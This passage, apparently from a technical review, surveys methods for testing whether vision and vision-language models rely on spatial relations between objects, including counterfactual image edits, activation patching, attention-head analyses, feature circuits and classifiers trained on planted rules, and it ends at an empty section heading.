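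Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the user more control by building a concept bottleneck into the diffusion model. The user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant parts of the picture. They tested this on benchmarks including CelebA, a collection of portraits. As in an ordinary bottleneck, the user has no switch for how the objects are arranged. The method is also designed to preserve correlations between features. This helps make the pictures realistic but makes reliance harder to measure, because switching off one concept may also change others that usually accompany it.

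Researchers can also edit concepts inside the network without producing a picture. In one example from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a network labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Replacing the internal pattern for the road with the pattern for a building changed the label to "apartment building". Replacing the building with an airplane changed it to "runway". Removing either concept without adding another did not change the label. These edits test which things the network detects in the scene, without changing their positions.

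None of these methods is designed to change a relation. Most start from the desired label and search for an image that produces it, whereas measuring the relation effect requires choosing the change first and then observing the label. A search guided by the classifier can also find adversarial examples, which are tiny changes that fool the classifier but mean nothing to people. An edit made without using the classifier is much less likely to exploit such weaknesses.

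### Breaking and preserving edits in CAGE-SGG

The software in *CAGE-SGG* proposes relations such as (cup, on, table) for a scene graph, then tests each one with an edit meant to break the relation and another meant to preserve it. The breaking edit depends on the kind of evidence the relation needs. For "on" it disturbs contact or relative height, and for "inside" it masks or shifts the contained object. Preserving edits include replacing the background, changing colours and cropping slightly.

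Let $s$ be the relation's original score, $s^-$ the score after the breaking edit and $s^0$ the score after the preserving edit. The validity score is

$$q=\ln\bigl(1+e^{\,s-s^-}\bigr)-\lambda_{\text{inv}}\,|s-s^0|,$$

and the software adds a multiple of $q$ to $s$ to decide whether to keep the relation. The first term rewards a large drop after the breaking edit, and the second penalises any change after the preserving edit.

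The quantity $q$ is close to the relation effect. If $s-s^-$ replaces the logarithm, $\lambda_{\text{inv}}$ is 1 and the preserving edit lowers the score, then $q=(s-s^-)-(s-s^0)=s^0-s^-$. The logarithm makes $q$ harder to interpret, because a relation whose score neither edit changes gets $\ln 2\approx0.69$ instead of zero. So $q$ is useful for comparing candidates, but it does not measure how much the score depends on the relation.

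The full system responded correctly to breaking edits 74.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the best earlier generator. Its stability under preserving edits was 83.5%, compared with 76.9%. The edits contradicted 12.8% of its confident predictions, compared with 20.7%. But *CAGE-SGG* trained its system on the same kinds of edits it used in the test, and the earlier generators had no such training.

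A more convincing test uses common pairs of objects in uncommon or contradictory relations, such as a person and a horse that the person isn't riding. Accuracy on this test rose from 54.1% to 63.8%, so more than a third of the answers were still wrong.

Many of the edits meant to break a relation also remove more than the relation. Masking the table would lower the score for "cup on table" even if the generator only checked whether both objects were present. In a comparison of training methods, responses were correct 68.7% of the time after training that masked one of the objects, 71.4% after training that changed the geometry, and 74.9% after training that used a mixture suited to each relation, compared with 64.8% without any such training.

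Some of these edits change only the generator's internal features, so they don't have to produce a realistic picture, but they require access to the model. *CAGE-SGG* also evaluates relations in a scene graph rather than the labels of a separate classifier. To explain a classifier's "riding" label, we would have to replace $s$ with that classifier's score and edit the picture itself.

### Twelve ways to change a layout

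A precise edit needs a list of what may change and what must stay fixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide such lists for twelve operators in *CST-Bench* and use them to write 7,082 questions about Visual Genome photographs. A typical question asks where a lamp would be relative to a television if someone moved the lamp backwards.

| Operator | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror a pair | Left and right | Identities, number of objects, vertical relation |
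| Mirror three or more objects | All left–right orders | Identities, number, vertical relations |
| Swap two objects | The relation between them | Identities, number, attributes |
| Swap two objects near a third | Their relation to the third | The third object, identities, number |
| Change distance, keep relation | Distance only | "Near" or "far", direction, order in the picture, identities |
| Cross the near–far boundary | Near and far | Side of the reference object, identities, relation along the other axis |
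| Move sideways across an object | Left and right | Identities, number, vertical relation |
| Move vertically across an object | Above and below | Identities, number, horizontal relation |
| Move vertically without crossing | Near and far | Identities, number, horizontal relation |
| Move in depth across an object | In front and behind | Identities, number, left–right and above–below relations |
| View from the back | In front and behind | The physical scene |
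| View from the opposite side | Left and right | The physical scene |

The two distance operators suggest a pair of edits. One moves an object but keeps it "near" the other object, and the second moves it from "near" to "far". If the movements are of similar size, the difference in score shows whether the boundary between "near" and "far" matters. Swapping two objects is useful because both places stay occupied, so the score should not change if the classifier only detects whether something is in each place. Mirroring isolates a relation less well because it reverses every left–right relation among the selected objects, and mirroring a whole photograph also reverses any writing in it.

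For most operators, the software calculates relations from the centres of boxes drawn around the objects. If the centre of the cup's box is higher than that of the table's box, the cup is "above" the table, whether it rests on the table or hangs in the air. The twelve operators therefore don't include "on", "holding" or "wearing", which depend on contact. Moving an object can also change its relation to everything else in the scene, so an edit can change only one relation from a chosen list, but it can't keep every other distance in the picture the same.

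Li and colleagues record each new layout as data and don't produce the edited picture. Their benchmark tests whether a model can predict the result of a change it isn't shown. Of the ten small open models they tested, the best answered 49.4% of the questions correctly. It scored 96.3% when objects moved across or away from one another and 25.0% on swaps.

*MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on similar questions about three photographs of the same room. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged between 8% and 31% across six kinds of task, while the majority answer of three people was correct 81% to 97% of the time. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to edit the image rather than ask the model a question such as "What would your answer be if the person stood beside the horse?"

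### How often an image editor gets the relation right

The best evidence on whether current software can make such edits comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026). The study used Google's Gemini to edit photographs so that they contradicted common expectations. For spatial relations, a language model rewrote the caption to change only the relation between two objects. Gemini then edited the photograph to match, with instructions to keep the background, lighting and objects' appearance unchanged.

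Two annotators checked every picture without knowing which answer it should show. Each chose an answer and judged the picture's quality. Wang and colleagues kept a picture only if both annotators chose the intended answer and approved its quality.

| Edited property | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2 |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9 |
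| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6 |
| Spatial relation | 208 | 80 | 38.5 |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4 |

Reasons for rejecting a picture included hidden or cropped objects, visible editing boundaries, broken textures, blur, and a mismatch with the instruction. A spatial relation also had to fit exactly one of the six possible answers. Wang and colleagues do not say how many pictures were rejected for each reason, so it is unclear how often Gemini misplaced the object and how often it placed it correctly but damaged the picture.

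The rate of 38.5% may be too low for ordinary edits. The instructions asked for the relation that would make the caption feel most unnatural, and putting a person beside a horse is probably easier than putting a chair on top of a lamp. The study also kept at most 40 pictures for each answer, and the 80 accepted pictures exactly fill the remaining places. If it counted good pictures beyond that quota as rejected, the true rate is higher.

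Even at this rate, relation edits are feasible for an experiment with a few hundred photographs. Getting 100 acceptable breaking edits would take about 260 candidates and 520 human judgments. The preserving edits need checking too, though they should fail less often. The larger concern is that if Gemini fails most often on the strangest layouts, the accepted pictures will over-represent the more familiar ones.

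### What the edited layouts revealed

Qwen3-VL 32B, an open vision-language model, named the correct spatial relation in 83.2% of the pictures with usual layouts but only 41.2% of those edited to change the layout. Wang and colleagues had also passed the usual pictures through Gemini, which reproduced them without changing the relation. This works like a preserving edit, so Gemini's style probably doesn't explain the gap.

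The two groups also differed in their answers. The original sources had no examples with the answers "top" or "bottom", while the quotas imply that all 80 altered pictures have one of these two answers. The model may therefore have had trouble with the answers as well as with the unusual layouts. But it named 80.8% of relations correctly for simple coloured shapes with the same six answers, so it could use these words at least some of the time.

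Showing the models 16 solved examples before the question helped only a little on altered layouts. Accuracy rose by 5.2 percentage points for the 32B model and 12.3 for the 235B model, but fell by 3.4 for the 8B model. With 80 pictures, a gain of 5.2 points is about four more correct answers. On altered leg counts, 16 examples raised the 32B model's accuracy by 32.6 points.

Wang and colleagues interpret such gains as evidence that models can detect the correct answer but that expectations override it. For spatial relations, this explains only a small part of the 32B model's errors, since the model still got more than half of the altered layouts wrong.

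These results measure something slightly different from the relation effect. When a model's task is to name the relation, its answer should change after an edit that breaks the relation, and if it doesn't, that suggests the model relies on the usual layout. A classifier of rooms or animals, however, should often give the same answer after such an edit. The size of a relation effect therefore doesn't show by itself whether the model is at fault.

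### Relations that an edit cannot isolate

Some relations can't change without changing the objects as well. If an editor moves a cup away from a hand but leaves the fingers curled, the picture shows a hand gripping nothing. Redrawing the hand fixes this, but then the edit will also change the output of a classifier that recognises "holding" from curled fingers alone. "Riding" has the same problem because a rider sits with legs apart. To test posture separately, an editor can show the person sitting in the same position on a fence next to the horse, and then standing in the same place.

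Moving an object behind another usually changes how much of it is visible. A dog behind a sofa may show only its head, so the score could fall because most of the dog is hidden. A suitable control would hide the same part of the dog behind something else, such as a plant, while keeping the dog in front of the sofa. Position and visibility are also linked in some of Yu and colleagues' questions, where moving an object makes it appear in or disappear from another camera's view. *CST-Bench* avoids part of this problem by excluding edits that would move an object outside the picture.

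A model may also become less certain about an image of a horse standing on a person simply because it has seen few such pictures, even if it doesn't use the relation in its normal predictions. Choosing a common replacement, such as a person standing beside a horse, reduces this risk.

The opposite edit puts a standing person on the horse. If this raises the "riding" score above that of a matched control, unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, because an odd picture would normally make the model less confident. Testing both directions gives much stronger evidence than testing either alone, although posture still needs its own control.

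### Rendered, pasted and generated pictures

Computer-rendered scenes give the most control, because a program can move one object by an exact distance, keep every other object fixed, and recalculate the shadows. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses simple pictures of this kind, with three squares, shapes or real-world objects of equal size at equal distances. A model that does well on such pictures may not do well on photographs. Qwen3-VL 32B was about twice as accurate on simple coloured shapes as on the altered photographs, where strong expectations conflicted with the picture.

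Cutting and pasting keeps real objects and gives exact control over their positions. It works best for left and right, where an object can move without changing its size or the side that faces the camera. The same paper combined pairs of photographs that shared a central object to make 1,074 pictures with an object on each side, but this method could produce only horizontal relations. Moving an object in depth would require resizing it and hiding whatever it now covers. Like the background swaps described earlier, pasting can leave a rider with the wrong shadow or no contact with the ground, so it also needs a pasted-back control.

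Generative editing is the only practical choice for contact relations in existing photographs, because it can redraw the hand, the shadow and the covered part of the sofa. It also gives the least control, since the generator may make unintended changes to a face, a texture or a distant object. Comparing the edited picture with the original pixel by pixel outside the moved objects would catch some of these changes. For a small study, photographing the same objects in two arrangements avoids most of the trade-off if the camera and lighting stay fixed.

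For open vision-language models, researchers can also change a relation without editing the pixels. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) changes the internal code for the position of each piece of the picture while keeping the content fixed. This avoids holes, shadows and redrawn hands, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the altered input may not match any photograph the model could receive.

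## Finding where a vision model computes relations

Editing a photograph can show that the "riding" score depends on the person being on the horse, but not how the model detects this. When a model's internals are public, researchers can look for the part of the computation that compares the person and the horse.

Most of this research is on transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. Attention heads, usually a dozen or more per layer, move information between patches. The rest of the layer processes each patch separately, so the model can relate objects in different patches only through attention. A vision-language model also processes the words of the prompt and predicts its answer from the activations at the last position.

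### Activation patching and similarity analysis

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model gives "riding" log-odds of 2 for a picture of a person on a horse and −1 for a picture of the same person beside the horse. A researcher runs the model again on the second picture, but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the first picture. If the log-odds rise to 1.1, patching this head alone restores 2.1 of the 3 points, or 70% of the difference. Repeating this for every head shows which heads affect the log-odds most.

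The result depends on everything that differs between the two runs. If only the rider wears a helmet, a head that detects helmets could restore part of the score.

Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, compares how a layer groups a set of pictures with how it would group them if it encoded a particular property. Take four pictures: a person on a horse, a person beside a horse, a cat on a table and a cat beside a table. The similarities in this example are invented:

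| Pair of pictures | Similarity in the layer | Expected if the layer groups by object | Expected if it groups by relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on horse, cat on table | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Person beside horse, cat beside table | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Person on horse, person beside horse | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat on table, cat beside table | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Person on horse, cat beside table | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
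| Cat on table, person beside horse | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The measured similarities correlate at −0.19 with the object pattern and 0.93 with the relation pattern, so this layer groups the pictures mainly by relation. Later layers may not use that grouping, which is why researchers usually combine this analysis with patching.

### Judging whether two objects are the same

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied one of the simplest relations, whether two objects are the same. In their easier task, the model decides whether two coloured shapes in a picture match in both colour and shape. In the harder task, a picture contains two pairs of shapes, and the model decides whether both pairs show the same relation. For example, two identical red squares show the same relation as two identical blue stars, and a mismatched pair shows the same relation as another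 mismatched pair.

They fine-tuned existing vision transformers on these tasks. Those based on CLIP and DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on new pictures. In the CLIP model, attention stayed mostly within each object during the first half of the network, which they call the perceptual stage. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked in layer 5 or 6, at the start of the relational stage. In the harder task, attention between the pairs peaked in a later layer.

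Attention weights alone don't show what the model uses, so Lepori and colleagues also changed the activations. They located the part of an object's activations that encodes colour and replaced it with the code for another colour. This could turn a "different" judgement into "same" when the objects differed only in colour. The edits worked for colour and shape separately in the early layers but not from layer 5 onwards, which suggests that the model had already compared the objects by then.

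They then gave both objects colour or shape codes that the model had never produced. The comparison worked well on codes made by adding two existing ones, less well on blends, and not at all on random numbers. The model was therefore doing more than looking up a memorised list of matching objects, but its comparison didn't extend to arbitrary inputs.

The best evidence for an internal relation comes from the harder task. Lepori and colleagues found one direction in the activations that stood for "same" and another that stood for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair in layer 5 reliably made the model treat that pair as mismatched, while adding the direction that already fitted the pair, as a control, had little effect. The correct final answer also depends on the other pair, so the same change should turn the answer to "different" in some pictures and to "same"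 in others, which a direction that only pushed the model towards one answer couldn't do.

To study failures, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on a limited set of colour and shape combinations. They added one training goal that encouraged the network to encode colour and shape separately, and another that encouraged attention within objects first and between objects later.

| Extra training goal | Easier task, test accuracy (%) | Easier task, new combinations (%) | Harder task, test accuracy (%) | Harder task, new combinations (%) |
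|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6 | 86.1 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Attention in stages | 93.9 | 92.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Both | Not reported | Not reported | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either goal alone fixed most of the failures on the easier task, but the harder task needed both. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a fault in either the perceptual or the relational stage can stop a model from learning the relation. The evidence for a fault in one particular stage is less clear, because the attention goal acts on both. Repairing a model by retraining it also differs from finding the faulty stage in a model that is already trained.

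These models had practised judging sameness. An ordinary image classifier has no such training, so it may not make the comparison at all.

### How a model keeps track of which object is which

A model that detects "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" still has to match each colour to its shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL 7B, an open vision-language model, does this. They gave the model pictures of coloured shapes, each with a caption describing all but one shape, and had it describe the remaining shape.

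Similarity analysis at the last word of the prompt suggested that the model first computed the missing object's position and then used it to look up the object's colour and shape. The activations reflected position most strongly around layer 19, and colour and shape in later layers.

The patching experiments tested this with a design that separates the two steps. Suppose a red square is on the left, a blue circle is on the right, and the caption already mentions the red square, so the next word should be "blue". The researchers copy the output of one head from a run on another picture, with the same caption:

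| Picture that supplies the head's output | If the head carries a position | If the head carries a colour |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects with their places swapped | Answer changes to "red" | Answer stays "blue" |
| Green star in place of the blue circle | Answer stays "blue" | Answer changes to "green" |

When the objects swap places, the missing object is still the blue circle, but it is now on the left. A head that carries "left" therefore directs the model to the red square in the original picture. Assouel and colleagues found heads that carry positions mainly in layers 18 to 21 and heads that carry features mainly in layers 21 to 27.

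The researchers confirmed the role of position by changing the keys of the image patches, which are the numbers that determine how strongly an attention head attends to each patch. They averaged the difference between the keys at two places over many pictures, which removes most information about particular objects. They then used this average difference to swap the keys of two objects in a new picture. After this swap in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the colour of the wrong object in 93 to 99% of cases. The same change in earlier layers had much less effect.

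Weak position codes also explain some of the model's errors. On grids of nine objects, accuracy was 99% when the objects looked distinct and 89% when they shared colours and shapes. Replacing the weak code with an average code for the correct position raised the lower figure to 94%. On grids of 16, accuracy was 79% for distinct objects and 59% for similar ones, rising to 70% with the replacement. The replacement closed about half of the gap on both grids, so the other half probably has other causes.

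To detect that the square is left of the circle, the model has to compare their positions, which a position code alone does not do. Assouel and colleagues did not look for a component that makes this comparison. But an explanation of a relation also needs to identify the objects involved, and position codes are a plausible way to do so.

### Matching an object or matching a relation

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, looked for the comparison itself, using a task that psychologists give to children and apes. The model sees two sample pictures with a made-up label such as "XXX". One might show a small, a large and a small blue circle, and the other the same pattern of sizes in red triangles. The model then chooses which of two further pictures is also an "XXX":

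- the relational match, with the pattern small, large, small in green squares;
- the object match, which reuses the blue circle and red triangles but breaks the pattern.

The 25 kinds of pattern involve colour and size. Each of the 729 trials runs twice, first with the relational match as image A and then as image B.

Larger models generally chose the relational match more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate rose from 50.0% for the 0.8B model to 89.3% for the 9B model, then fell slightly to 85.9% for the 27B model. The rise may partly reflect learning to do the task at all. A model that always answers "A" also scores exactly 50% over the two orders, and Minegishi and colleagues describe the 2B model as the smallest Qwen3.5 without a bias towards "A". A change in preference is clearer in Gemma-4, whose smallest version chose the relational match in only 26.3% of trials and whose largest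 chose it in 100%.

The models could have used a shortcut, because only the object match contained more than one shape. Removing this difference changed the results of six models by less than 2 percentage points. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 100% on the main task. When the shared relation was the number of objects instead, they scored 82.5%, 93.0% and 99.0%, respectively.

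For the similarity analysis, Minegishi and colleagues compared the activations at the end of each of the four pictures. In the early layers of the 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models, the object match was closest to the samples. The relational match overtook it about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model. They call the early pattern an object circuit and the late pattern a relational circuit.

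In the 0.8B model, the object pattern dominated in every layer. If that pattern had determined the answers, the model would have chosen the object match nearly every time, but it scored 50%. Similarity alone therefore can't establish what a model uses. The object and relational scores are also not independent, since a layer that fitted the object pattern perfectly would score −0.5 on the relational pattern.

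### Three heads in Gemma-4-26B

To find the components responsible, Minegishi and colleagues patched each head of Gemma-4-26B at the position where the model predicts its answer. They copied activations from a run where image B was the relational match into a run where image A was, and measured how far the answer shifted from "A" to "B". Most heads had almost no effect. The strongest, head 12 in layer 28, shifted the log-odds by 1.02. A head in layer 12 had the opposite effect, and they interpret it as supporting the object match. In six other models, a few heads in the second half of the network also accounted for most of the relational effect.

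They then set the strongest heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero and ran 30 difficult trials in both orders:

| Heads set to zero | Relational match, direct answer (%) | Relational match, step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Strongest one | 86.7 | 100.0 |
| Strongest three | 50.0 | 100.0 |

The model needs these heads when it answers directly, but not when it writes out its reasoning first. Apparently, it can also reach the same answer through the text it produces.

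It is less clear whether the three heads carry the *relation*. In the patching experiment, the position of the relational match and the correct answer letter always changed together, so a head that detected the relation would have the same effect as one that only passed on the finished answer, "A" or "B". Running every trial in both orders cancels a fixed preference for one letter, but it doesn't separate these two possibilities, because a head that only passes on the correct letter also switches letters when the order changes.

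The zeroing experiment has the same ambiguity. A model that had identified the relational match but couldn't convert its choice into a letter would also drop to chance. The 50.0% result fits this explanation rather well. If the relational heads had been competing with an object circuit, removing them should have pushed the answers towards the object match, and so below 50%, unless the object circuit was too weak to decide the answer. The strongest head is also very near the end of the 30-layer network, where one would expect the model to have already chosen its answer.

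However, when the model reasoned step by step, it still wrote the right letter without the three heads, so they are not necessary for writing letters in general. But its written reasoning may already have identified the matching image, and the model could have copied the letter from there.

Minegishi and colleagues also tested the heads on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from coloured grids and answers with a new grid instead of a letter. In Gemma-4-26B, zeroing the three heads reduced the share of correct cells more than zeroing three random heads did. The same was true of Gemma-4-31B's own top three heads. The heads therefore seem to do more than choose between "A" and "B". They might still contribute to direct answers of any kind, and random heads are a weak comparison because most heads do very little.

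The published controls do not rule out that the heads carry the answer instead of the relation. A simple check would be to zero the heads and ask a question that involves no relation, such as which image contains a green square. If accuracy on that question also fell to chance, the heads would be carrying answers.

Patching the activations at the sample pictures would be even more informative. Researchers could keep images A and B fixed, change only the samples so that their pattern matches B instead of A, and copy the activations at the samples from one run to the other. Because the model processes the samples before A and B, these activations can't contain the answer letter. If the model's choice changed even when the new samples had the same colours and shapes as the old ones, the activations would have to contain information about the pattern.

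### Feature circuits

A head may do several jobs at once, so other researchers break activations into smaller units called features, ideally with one meaning each. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. A transcoder instead uses features to approximate the part of a layer that processes each patch separately. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes feature circuits as directed graphs that show how such features influence one another and the model's output.

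*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds these graphs from sparse autoencoders at every layer. The importance of a link from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u'),$$

where $m$ is the class score and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. Suppose a "graffiti" feature is 2 above its median, each unit of it raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises the class score by 3. The link then has an importance of $2\times0.5\times3=3$.

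One vision transformer recognised a freight car from features for graffiti, a container and wheels. Graffiti is common on freight cars in the training pictures but doesn't make something a freight car. When the researchers removed such misleading features for seven classes, the model became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading feature (AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904), and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Feature circuits are therefore a promising way to find and reduce a model's dependence on context.

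The links are dependencies inside the model, like the links in a concept graph, not relations in the image. The method averages each feature over all patches, so the link from "graffiti" to "freight car" doesn't show whether the graffiti is on the car or on a wall behind it.

The same is true of Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), who traced how models recognise abstract ideas in icons in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. In one circuit, a "fire" feature contributes to "angry". They also average over patches, and they name each feature by checking which annotated concepts tend to appear when it is active. A feature that responded to two things being close together would be named after one of them, unless the list of concepts included their closeness.

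If a model detects the relation "on", this is more likely to appear as a feature than as a link between features. In the residual replacement model, a feature for the left side of an object draws on features for positions in the picture. The people who labelled the model's features also found middle-layer features that seemed to respond to the space between two objects. Researchers could test whether any of these respond to a person on a horse but not to the same person beside it.

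Even then, the circuit would leave out the attention step, which is the only place the model can combine information from two separate objects. The residual replacement model skips over the attention heads and captures their effects indirectly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends feature circuits to models that answer in text and tests them with interventions, but its transcoders also replace the part of each layer that works on one position at a time, not the attention heads. A feature circuit could therefore show that "person on horse" became active without showing how the model compared the person's position with the horse's.

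### From a circuit to one photograph

To explain why a model labelled one photograph "riding", researchers would need a detector for a named relation, a way to link it to the right person and horse, and evidence that both work on natural images.

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, come closest to a named detector. They gave models four example pictures in which the answer was always the object in a certain relation to another, such as the object above it. They found the ten heads that did most to convey this relation and summed their average outputs into a vector that stands for "above". Adding this vector to a prompt without examples should make the model name the object above. Because the right answer is a different object in each picture, a head that only carried an answer letter would not help.

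On artificial pictures with new objects, Qwen3-VL 4B answered correctly 21.3% of the time with four examples and 23.3% with the untrained vector. After Fu and colleagues trained the vector on 1,000 further examples, accuracy rose to 72.2%. The model can therefore find an object by its relation when given the trained vector, but the small gain from the untrained vector is weak evidence that the heads already contained the relation. The trained vectors also beat four examples on real photographs.

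These vectors work more as prompts for an object than as detectors of a relation. The vector for "riding" leads the model to predict what the person is riding. Fu and colleagues also describe a way to infer the relation from a given second object, by measuring how strongly each relation's vector makes the model predict that object. If "riding" makes "horse" much more likely than "holding" or "wearing" does, the model can recognise that the person is riding the horse. This doesn't show that the model used the relation to choose the label.

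Linking the relation to its objects may be easier. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that activations show whether two patches belong to the same object, even in a picture with four identical cars. In a photograph with a rider and a bystander, researchers could swap the two people's position codes and check whether the model then treats the bystander as the rider.

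In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL 7B could name the relation between objects, such as "left of" or "behind", in 614 real photographs of household objects and furniture. The model was correct in 96.1% of cases. They then replaced the activations for one object's patches with an average. The model's success at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on relations fell only to 94.8%.

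Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs only a rough layout, not exact outlines. That is plausible, but the replaced patches may stand out and so show where the object was. Neighbouring patches may also contain information about the object, because the image encoder had already mixed information between patches. When they replaced a slightly larger area, accuracy fell to 89.7%.

Liu and colleagues also patched heads and found that only two or three of the ten heads most important for relations were also among the ten most important for locating objects. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that only a few heads matter for locating objects. But Liu and colleagues compared photographs with and without the object, so a head that only detected the object's presence could be mistaken for a relation head. Comparing photographs with the same object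 on the left and on the right would be a better test.

In a complete test on the riding photograph, researchers could find a direction for "on" using many pairs of objects, check that it works for pairs they left out, and remove it from the activations for this person and horse. If the "riding" score falls about as much as it does when they edit the photograph itself, the two kinds of evidence support each other. Removing the direction for an unrelated relation, such as "left of", should have little effect on the score.

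Outsiders can't do this with closed models, and it takes a lot of work even with open ones. Patching every head of Gemma-4-26B, for example, takes at least 480 runs for each pair of inputs. The explanation might also apply only to direct answers, since the same model reached the relational match without its three strongest relational heads when it reasoned step by step.

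## Tests that would show relational explanations help

To show that a relational explanation helps, researchers have to establish, in order, that it names relations the model uses, that it adds something to the same explanation without the relations, and that it lets people do something better, such as predict when the model will fail. The order matters because people can learn from an explanation that is wrong about the model, and because a plain list of objects may help them just as much.

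### Planting a relation in a classifier

Nobody knows for certain what an off-the-shelf classifier relies on, but researchers can train classifiers on a rule they have chosen themselves. They could take one set of pictures and label it twice:

| Picture | Label set by the relation | Label set by co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a horse | Yes | Yes |
| Person beside a horse | No | Yes |
| Person alone or horse alone | No | No |

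Training the same kind of network on each column gives a relation classifier and a co-occurrence classifier. They have seen the same pictures, and they should be equally accurate on ordinary test pictures in which a person and a horse appear together only when the person is riding. The researchers then apply the explanation method to both networks, using riding pictures, and count how often it gives "person on horse" as a reason. For the relation classifier this is a hit, and for the co-occurrence classifier it is a false alarm. Here are three invented methods, each explaining 100 pictures for each network:

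| Method | Hits | False alarms | Difference | Share of "person on horse" explanations that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every relation in the scene | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Lists relations between highlighted objects | 80 | 50 | 30 | 62 |
| Lists relations whose removal changes the score | 75 | 10 | 65 | 88 |

If the test used only the relation classifier, the method that lists everything would look best. Its false alarms show that it describes the picture rather than the network.

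A network trained on labels that depend on a relation may not learn to use that relation. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generated artificial lung nodules and graded them by a known rule. Under this rule, an oval outline raises a nodule's grade if the nodule has no internal structure and lowers it if it does. After training on 1,800 pictures, all five networks put at least 95% of nodules within one grade of the right answer, but they followed the rule about outlines only for nodules without internal structure. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) therefore separate the features that determine the label from those that influence the model, and judge explanations only against the features that influence the model.

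The relation classifier needs the same check. Its relation effect should be large, and its score should hardly change when the person and the horse move together.

Researchers should train several networks of each kind and report the spread of their results, because results can depend heavily on training settings. In *RelateAnything*, a test of whether a relation predictor responds to changes in layout gave results from 0.01 to 0.81, depending only on the learning rate of one part of the network.

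Researchers can also plant the rule at different strengths. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block that revealed the class to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10 points, and trained a classifier at each step. As a classifier relies more on the block, an explanation should give the real concepts less credit. For one concept method on a set of portraits, that credit instead rose sharply once the classifier depended entirely on the block. The correlation between the credit and the classifier's reliance on real concepts was −0.84. For relations, researchers could vary the share of "beside" pictures that carry the relational label.

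Success on artificial pictures may not carry over to photographs. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL could recognize photographs of construction sites where something might strike a worker. When the safe photographs contained the same two things as the dangerous ones, the model performed near chance. A detector for the relation, fitted to the model's activations on controlled pictures, had an AUC of 0.521 on natural photographs, barely better than guessing. According to the study, a model can also do well through co-occurrence alone if many of the safe photographs lack one of the two things, so the "beside" pictures are essential.

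### A test with two trained models

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind on vision-language models. Its pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one training set, some red squares are on the wrong side, so the model has to use "left of". In the other, every red square is on the correct side, so counting red squares is enough.

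They trained the same architecture on each set. The counting model had 100% accuracy on its own kind of picture and 49% on pictures with misplaced squares. On questions with two reference objects, this fell to 8%. The two models behave very differently, and a good explanation should reflect that.

The explanation methods mostly failed to distinguish the relational model from the counting model. MultiViz assigned about 44% of its credit to the relevant objects for both models. MultiSHAP, which scores pairs of words and image regions with a Shapley formula, assigned them 62% for the relational model and 69% for the counting model. EMAP, which estimates how much a model combines the picture with the question, attributed about 60% of the counting model's predictive power to combining the two.

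Belsare and colleagues conclude that these methods can't distinguish spatial reasoning from a shortcut. The similar scores support this, but some of the supposed errors are debatable. Counting red squares requires both the picture and the question, because the question gives the colour, so EMAP's 60% may correctly describe an interaction in the output. Belsare and colleagues also count credit on misplaced red squares as an error for the relational model, although that model needs the squares' positions to exclude them. Their main scores measure whether the credit falls on the right objects, so naming "left of" would not raise them. CoReX and the scene-graph counterfactuals do name relations, so they would suit a version of this test that scores the names.

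### Benchmarks with a known answer

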